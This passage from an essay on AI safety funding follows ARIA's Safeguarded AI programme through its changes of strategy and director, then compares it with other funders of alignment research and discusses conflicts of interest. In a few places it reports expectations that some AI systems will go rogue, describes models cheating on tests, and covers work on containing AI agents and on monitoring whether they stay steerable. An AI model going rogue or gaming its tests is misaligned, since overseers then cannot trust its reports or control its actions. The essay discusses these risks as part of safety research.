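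He narrowed the theory work at about the same time. The mathematician John Baez described the change in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth. Baez helped to develop some of the mathematics but has no part in the programme. He wrote that all but a few of the theory teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could now do what they liked. The original plan had been for one mathematician, David Jaz Myers, to integrate everybody's formalisms, which Baez thought would be a huge job. The remaining teams would build some example applications and software for programming with category theory, a general theory of how systems fit together. Baez was reporting conversations with people involved and apologised for any errors.

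### The second assumption to fail

ARIA next dropped the second phase of Applications (TA3), in which the chosen teams would have built products for physical systems. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that fast progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is useful for both good and harmful purposes.

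The gatekeeper depended on only a few companies holding the most dangerous models. Those companies could then offer customers verified controllers instead of direct access, and most people would never use the raw model. The applications were supposed to demonstrate this arrangement. Once anyone can download such a model, attackers can use it without a gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use one. ARIA concluded that it would do more good by strengthening the systems that attackers are likely to target.

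The diplomatic plan was also dropped. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple went further in the July interview, saying that a general slowdown no longer made sense as a strategy for the countries involved because of China's drive to make its own advanced chips. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes that well-behaved ones will use formal proofs to establish trust among themselves and form a defensive alliance.

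### A new director and a new thesis

Dalrymple stepped down as programme director in the spring of 2026, sooner than Gur had led MPs to expect, and became a technical adviser. Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, replaced him. ARIA promised that the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

The programme's founder had by then changed his mind about the danger it was meant to address. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70%, and by July 2026 he put it below 5%. He explained that since 2025, successive models had begun to give wise answers to questions he had been asking them for years. He now works on what he calls "Alignment with Awakening", which aims to cultivate wisdom in AI systems, and concedes that he can't pass his evidence on to anyone else. A programme that depended on one person's conviction could easily have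 collapsed at this point, but Safeguarded AI had a deputy who knew the work and still believed in it.

Ammann's thesis has two technical areas, Tooling (TA1) and Applications (the new TA2). Her starting point is that AI agents can write software far faster than anyone can check it. The tools are meant to let many agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models, while people concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes now matter most. The programme is still due to end in late 2027.

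Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann's precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme that Fisher used to run. The programme's formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. The method did not spread because the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the software. Ammann is betting that AI can remove that obstacle.

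ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, well over a third of the programme's budget. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call opened on 4 September 2026, with quarterly reviews. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, teams funded through this call will work in eight-week sprints while a separate team tries to break what they build. After ARIA redrew its opportunity spaces in summer 2026, the programme moved from Mathematics for Safe AI to Trust Everything, Everywhere.

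The change of subject also greatly weakens the old objection. Software is already a formal object, so the world model no longer has to describe weather or human bodies. It still has to describe the hardware and what an attacker might do, and a proof will miss any attack that breaks the model's assumptions about either. But verifying real software has been done before, unlike verifying the behaviour of an AI system across a national grid.

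### What counts as failure here

The assumptions that failed were forecasts about the world outside the programme. AI progressed faster than Dalrymple expected, dangerous models became openly available, and governments did not converge on gatekeepers. These failures undermined his account of why his method would make the world safe, but they don't show that the method itself doesn't work. Faster progress probably makes the method easier to carry out, since better AI models should be better at finding proofs.

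ARIA left its boldest technical claims untested when it cancelled the later phases of Machine Learning and Applications. Dalrymple had set out to show that a controller with a certificate could outperform ordinary ones on a complex system, and that a real organisation would then adopt it. If the teams had tried and failed, other researchers would have learned something about the limits of formal guarantees, but they learned only that ARIA had found a better use for the money. ARIA published its reasons for the cancellation, which it has not done for the two computing projects that Bramhavar closed.

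It is harder to tell what happened to the theory projects. The *Funded projects* list on ARIA's website marks at least 7 of the 22 as "closed" and at least 11 as "active". "Closed" may only mean that a contract ended. Jade Master's project is listed as closed, although Baez named her among the people who would build applications for the narrower programme. And if Baez is right about how few remained in the main line of work, a team can be listed as active without being part of it.

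The results so far are mostly foundational. Myers and several colleagues were due to finish a "thesis" of about 300 pages in September 2026, setting out how the mathematics fits together. In April 2026, Myers and Matteo Capucci, who also has ARIA funding, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, a type of stability certificate, for systems with several parts. This matters for systems such as a grid, which is too big to certify in one piece. Other researchers are building Kolm, a database of proofs designed for many AI agents to use at once. It is at an early stage, but Dalrymple expects usable tools by the end of 2027.

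Among the application teams, ARIA singles out SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients, and is now working with companies to test its tools. This is useful preparation, but still some way short of the original goal of an AI system that runs something valuable with a guarantee.

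### Whether it is still alignment research

Even the first thesis was unusual as alignment research, because Dalrymple did not try to give the powerful AI better goals. In July 2026 he compared it to uranium, which is dangerous in itself but useful inside the right container. His plan still addressed the field's central worry of how people can benefit from an AI system whose intentions they can't verify.

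The new programme mostly protects other things from AI. A verified firewall will keep out human or machine attackers, but it does not make any AI system behave as its developers intend. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about the wider field. He supports using AI to produce verified software, but said it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

Some of the work, such as the project on containing AI agents, remains closer to the original purpose. Ammann also wants tools that let a small group supervise research by many agents. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on ARIA's tools, because it is harder for a model to fake a proof than to cheat on tests. Such training might make models more honest about their work, though it would also make them more capable.

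Ammann lists alignment among the programme's open questions. How much AI agents can help her teams depends on how reliable and well aligned the agents are. She therefore plans to keep monitoring whether current alignment methods still work on more advanced models and whether leading models will remain steerable through 2030. Safeguarded AI now relies mostly on other people's alignment research.

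## Programme directors, grant committees and philanthropists as funders of alignment research

Few people have directly compared the funders of alignment research. Goldstein and Kearney were able to check programme directors' choices against reviewers' scores in American energy research, but nobody seems to have done the same for alignment. Any comparison has to start from the funders' own rules and the arguments of their staff and critics, and much of it is inference.

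### How the other funders decide

The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, is the nearest thing to a conventional grant committee. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, using about £27 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The average grant was around £450,000.

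Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the proposal. The AI Security Institute kept sponsors off the final panel to prevent "advocacy bias", according to its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). ARIA does nearly the opposite, since the director who shapes the work also chooses who does it. The Alignment Project doesn't rely purely on a committee, though, because each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute first promised another round for summer 2026, but now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

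Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is far larger. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for funders and grant seekers, puts its public AI safety grants in 2025 at $400 million. The 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million. Staff usually find grants through their own research rather than through applications.

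Coefficient Giving said in a 2026 recruitment notice that it expected to give around $1 billion that year to AI safety and the prevention of biological catastrophes. Its average grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year. An ARIA programme director with £50 million to £80 million to spend over three to five years has £10 million to £27 million a year, so the two jobs involve broadly similar sums.

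The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller. According to EA Funds, which housed it, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. Its managers spent most of their time on research or running organisations and chose grants part-time. In 2026 they decided to close it, and EA Funds has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and expects most grants to be below $150,000.

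The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a procedure called the S-Process. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with several donors, uses it too. *Closing the LTFF*, the announcement by the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers, describes the procedure at Lightcone Commons: evaluators rank the projects, each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn also supplies his own estimates of what each grant would achieve, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

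Manifund is an online platform where regrantors each make their own funding decisions. Its public page *Where regrantors give* shows that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each. The page often gives the regrantors' reasons for their grants.

| Funder | Who decides | Typical award | Length | How work is stopped | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
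| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Programme director, with the chief executive's approval | £2.75 million on average in cybersecurity; much less for early theory | Within a programme of three to five years | Director reviews projects quarterly and can end those that no longer fit | Director and chief executive, to the board and Parliament |
| Alignment Project | Panel recommends, selection board decides | About £450,000 | Usually 4 to 24 months | Formal review if a team can't finish; possible partial refund | The institute, to ministers and its partners |
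| Coefficient Giving | Staff recommend, senior staff approve | About $1.8 million | Varies | Mainly by not renewing | Staff, to their donors |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | Part-time fund managers | About $43,000 | Varies | Mainly by not renewing | Managers, to their donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators advise, Tallinn decides | About $390,000 | Varies | Mainly by not renewing | Tallinn, whose money it is |
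| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | About $15,000 | Varies | Mainly by not renewing | The regrantor, by name and in public |

The last column is inference, because funders rarely say who takes the blame. The entries about not renewing are also inference, since that is the obvious way for a philanthropic funder to end its support.

ARIA's tolerance for failure is not unusual among these funders. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the same idea in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. For example, he considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. He was also willing to side with some experts against others, as ARIA's directors do.

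In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky worried that staff who had to justify every grant in public would avoid good ones that were hard to explain. ARIA, by contrast, requires its directors to publish a thesis before they launch a programme.

Like a programme director, a Manifund regrantor can decide alone what to fund. One regrantor, Joel Becker, supplied all $150,000 that Lyptus Research, a new Australian research group, raised on the platform. A programme director differs in having the power to plan a whole set of projects around one thesis and rearrange them after the money has gone out.

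### What a director can do that others can't

Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that each director spends hundreds of hours choosing projects to fit the thesis. Choosing them this way matters when the projects depend on one another, as they do in Safeguarded AI. A proof checker is of little use without a language for writing the models, and neither helps a power company until somebody builds an application.

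The Alignment Project's grants are not connected in this way. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design incentives and memory for AI systems, while two Stanford researchers are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Either project could succeed if the other failed. Sixty separate awards probably won't produce a set of tools that work together, if that is what alignment needs, but they seem the better choice if nobody yet knows which approach will work. Much of the disagreement about directors is about which of these describes the field.

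Scale is a more straightforward advantage, at least over the small funds. Safeguarded AI's £59 million is more than twice the Alignment Project's first round and about twice what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. But Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025 alone, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, which trains safety researchers. That team also helps to found new organisations, so, like a programme director, it can create a missing part of the field.

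Gur's argument that directors can back ideas that divide reviewers applies quite well to alignment. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to pass all five tests: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Most people doubted that Dalrymple's guarantees were practical, so a committee with a feasibility test might well have turned him down, even if it thought him original.

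The Alignment Project funded Scientist AI, an ambitious attempt to build an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. It comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who is also Safeguarded AI's Scientific Director. So a committee can back a speculative idea, at least from an applicant as prominent as Bengio. The S-Process gives less famous applicants a chance too, because a donor who mostly trusts one evaluator can fund a project that the others rank low.

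Directors can also change course quickly. The Alignment Project pays researchers monthly in arrears, against milestones, and if a team can't finish, a formal review may lead to the grant being ended or partly repaid. Those rules suit a project that has fallen behind, but not one that is on schedule and no longer worth doing, which was roughly Dalrymple's problem with the machine-learning call. A committee can also adapt by keeping its grants short. If they last six months, it can choose a new direction at the next round without cancelling any.

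### What depends on one person

Safeguarded AI lost its founding director and most of its original strategy within about six months. The Long-Term Future Fund was also vulnerable to losing key people. Its outgoing lead described the fund's record as mostly a reflection of "particular people's judgement", so the managers closed it rather than let new people run it under the same name. ARIA kept its programme going under Ammann, which suggests that an agency can continue a programme after its director leaves if it has a capable deputy.

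It is harder to protect the teams from a change in the director's thinking. When Dalrymple narrowed the theory work, researchers were left outside the main project even though their own results may have been good. An Alignment Project grantee doesn't face that risk, because the demand for its work doesn't depend on another team's thesis. Gur's answer, quoting the impression of ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, is that directors aren't "married to their ideas". That is reassuring about the directors, but less so for a team that has hired people to work on one of those ideas.

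Adding decision-makers does not guarantee more varied decisions either. Five Manifund regrantors separately gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. All five may have been right, but people who know the same researchers and read the same papers can also make the same mistake.

Allison Gardner's objection to ARIA's short terms applies particularly to foundational theory, because researchers who lose their funding just as the work gets going can end up spending more time looking for money than working. Clifford defended the terms by saying that ARIA should not make researchers dependent on a single funder, but this did not reassure Gardner. He said that in his experience as a venture capitalist, if you are still the next funder of something after three to five years, "something is actually wrong".

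Later in the hearing Clifford came back to her question. He said that ARIA is a small part of public research funding, so it can be "very opinionated", and that only a narrow slice of what Britain should fund is suitable for it. "We are not trying to do basic research," he said. That is a fair defence of the agency, but in making it Clifford concedes most of Gardner's point about theory, because the category theory that Safeguarded AI paid for is very basic research.

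Clifford's reply also assumes that somebody else will take over good work. There is certainly money for alignment research, but Coefficient Giving describes its bottleneck as "people, not funding" and has more promising opportunities than its staff can evaluate. A group of mathematicians leaving ARIA could therefore find a funder that has enough money to support them but no staff free to read their proposal.

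Gardner's objection applies even more strongly to the Alignment Project. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general, both well short of three years. One applicant complained that starting within about two weeks of signing left no time to recruit anyone. The institute answered that proposals could allow time for hiring, and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because it did.

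Independent researchers with ideas outside a director's thesis have the most to lose from the ARIA model. EA Funds argues that much early-stage funding begins with a funder's view of what ought to exist, and that an open call finds "projects nobody thought to ask for". The argument is about early-stage funders in general, but it describes a programme director very well. ARIA's opportunity seeds help only if the idea falls within one of the agency's chosen spaces.

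The Alignment Project accepts a wider range of subjects but is awkward for individual applicants. Its lead applicants need an employment contract with a host organisation, which rules out most doctoral students, although the institute may match an independent researcher with a host. Manifund suits individuals better. Its regrantors have paid $500 towards conference travel and $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety work.

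Private funders also face constraints. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead wrote that unusual grants, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund, and that these risks gradually affected which grants seemed worth considering. The new fund still plans to make such grants.

### When a failure can do harm

ARIA and Karnofsky both argue that one large success can make up for many failures. This reasoning holds if a failure wastes only time and money. Safety research can fail in a worse way, by producing a flawed method that people trust.

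A £10 million project with a 10% chance of producing a method worth £200 million has an expected benefit of £20 million, twice its cost, even though such a project usually fails. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the method is flawed, that people trust it anyway, and that an AI system they would otherwise have supervised closely does £1 billion of damage. The expected harm is then also £20 million, which cancels the benefit and leaves only the cost. Funding more projects of this kind would make matters worse, because each one adds to the expected harm.

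The figures are invented, but Safeguarded AI's original plan shows how it could happen. An operator might have trusted a valid certificate based on a faulty model of the grid, and removed the human supervision that would have prevented a blackout. Dalrymple's monitoring software and backup controller were meant to reduce this risk.

Karnofsky partly recognised this problem, noting that his list of great philanthropic successes measured the size of their effects, not whether the effects were good. He also advised funders to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to look harder for counterarguments when it could do a lot. A director who has spent months defending a thesis may be badly placed to look for those counterarguments, which is a reason to have outside reviewers.

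Safety funders still need not avoid risky research. An unproven idea about guarantees becomes dangerous only when a company or government relies on it, so a funder could reasonably tolerate failure in the research and then insist on hostile testing before anyone uses the result. ARIA's latest cybersecurity call partly does this by having a separate team attack what the others build.

### Independence from AI companies

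Alignment research sometimes produces results that AI companies would not welcome, so its funders' independence from those companies matters. ARIA's independence came into question in September 2026, when its chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he was to lead the company's work with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA.

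Officials had known about Clifford's job since 31 July, as the science minister, McDonald (2026), later told Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee. In August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not let the company profit from what he learned at ARIA. The public heard about the job on 2 September. Two days later Onwurah wrote to the government that the job was "a clear conflict of interest" because much of ARIA's research involves AI (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

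*UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said Clifford's roles there and at ARIA would not conflict. Clifford nevertheless decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor. For those two months, the government barred new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic, and ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

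Onwurah welcomed the resignation but told the government that "important questions remain", according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. She had asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping someone out of particular decisions. McDonald did not name one in his reply, though he ordered a review of how his department handles such cases.

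The danger to Safeguarded AI was probably small, because ARIA's board doesn't choose programmes or projects. But the chair speaks for the agency and helps decide how much risk it will accept, and a public body that funds work on controlling AI has good reason not to have a chair who is paid by an AI company. Fisher told the Lords that she understood the concern, that ARIA had played no part in the decision, and that its chair must not have a conflict of interest that impedes the agency.

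Peers questioned her at the same hearing, on 8 September, about ARIA's American partners. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of its "activation partners", which help turn its research into companies, were based in the United States. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners" and that foreign investors would end up with the best of ARIA's inventions, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Fisher replied that the partners had to set up operations in Britain and invest all the money there. She thought a company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from, and that keeping companies in the country was not ARIA's job alone.

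Drayson's worry about British prosperity seems less pressing for alignment research than for, say, a new medical device. If an American company makes its AI systems safer with ARIA's tools, people in Britain benefit too.

Critics complain that philanthropic funders are too close to AI companies and to the people they support. Karnofsky is an obvious example. According to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*, he married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, in 2017, while he was running Open Philanthropy. He stopped being the funder's co-chief executive in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025.

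In his 2016 essay, he openly defended close relationships in general. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and thought Open Philanthropy could miss some of its best grants if it excluded their advice. As safeguards, he proposed disclosing connections to whoever makes the decision, seeking out opposing views and consulting colleagues without such ties. Much of this happens in private, and the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with the groups it funds since August 2017, so outsiders have to take the safeguards largely on trust.

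Other funders disclose more about possible conflicts of interest. Lauren Mangla, a Manifund regrantor, gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and publicly noted that her employer was working with it on new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund is sending up to three quarters of its remaining money mainly through Lightcone Commons, which was started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

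The Alignment Project has the most direct financial link to AI companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of its £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA are also in the coalition. An independent panel assesses the proposals, which limits the companies' influence, but each funder can also apply its own criteria, which restores some of that influence. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead expects employees of AI companies to donate billions of dollars, so philanthropic funders may soon face the same problem on a larger scale.
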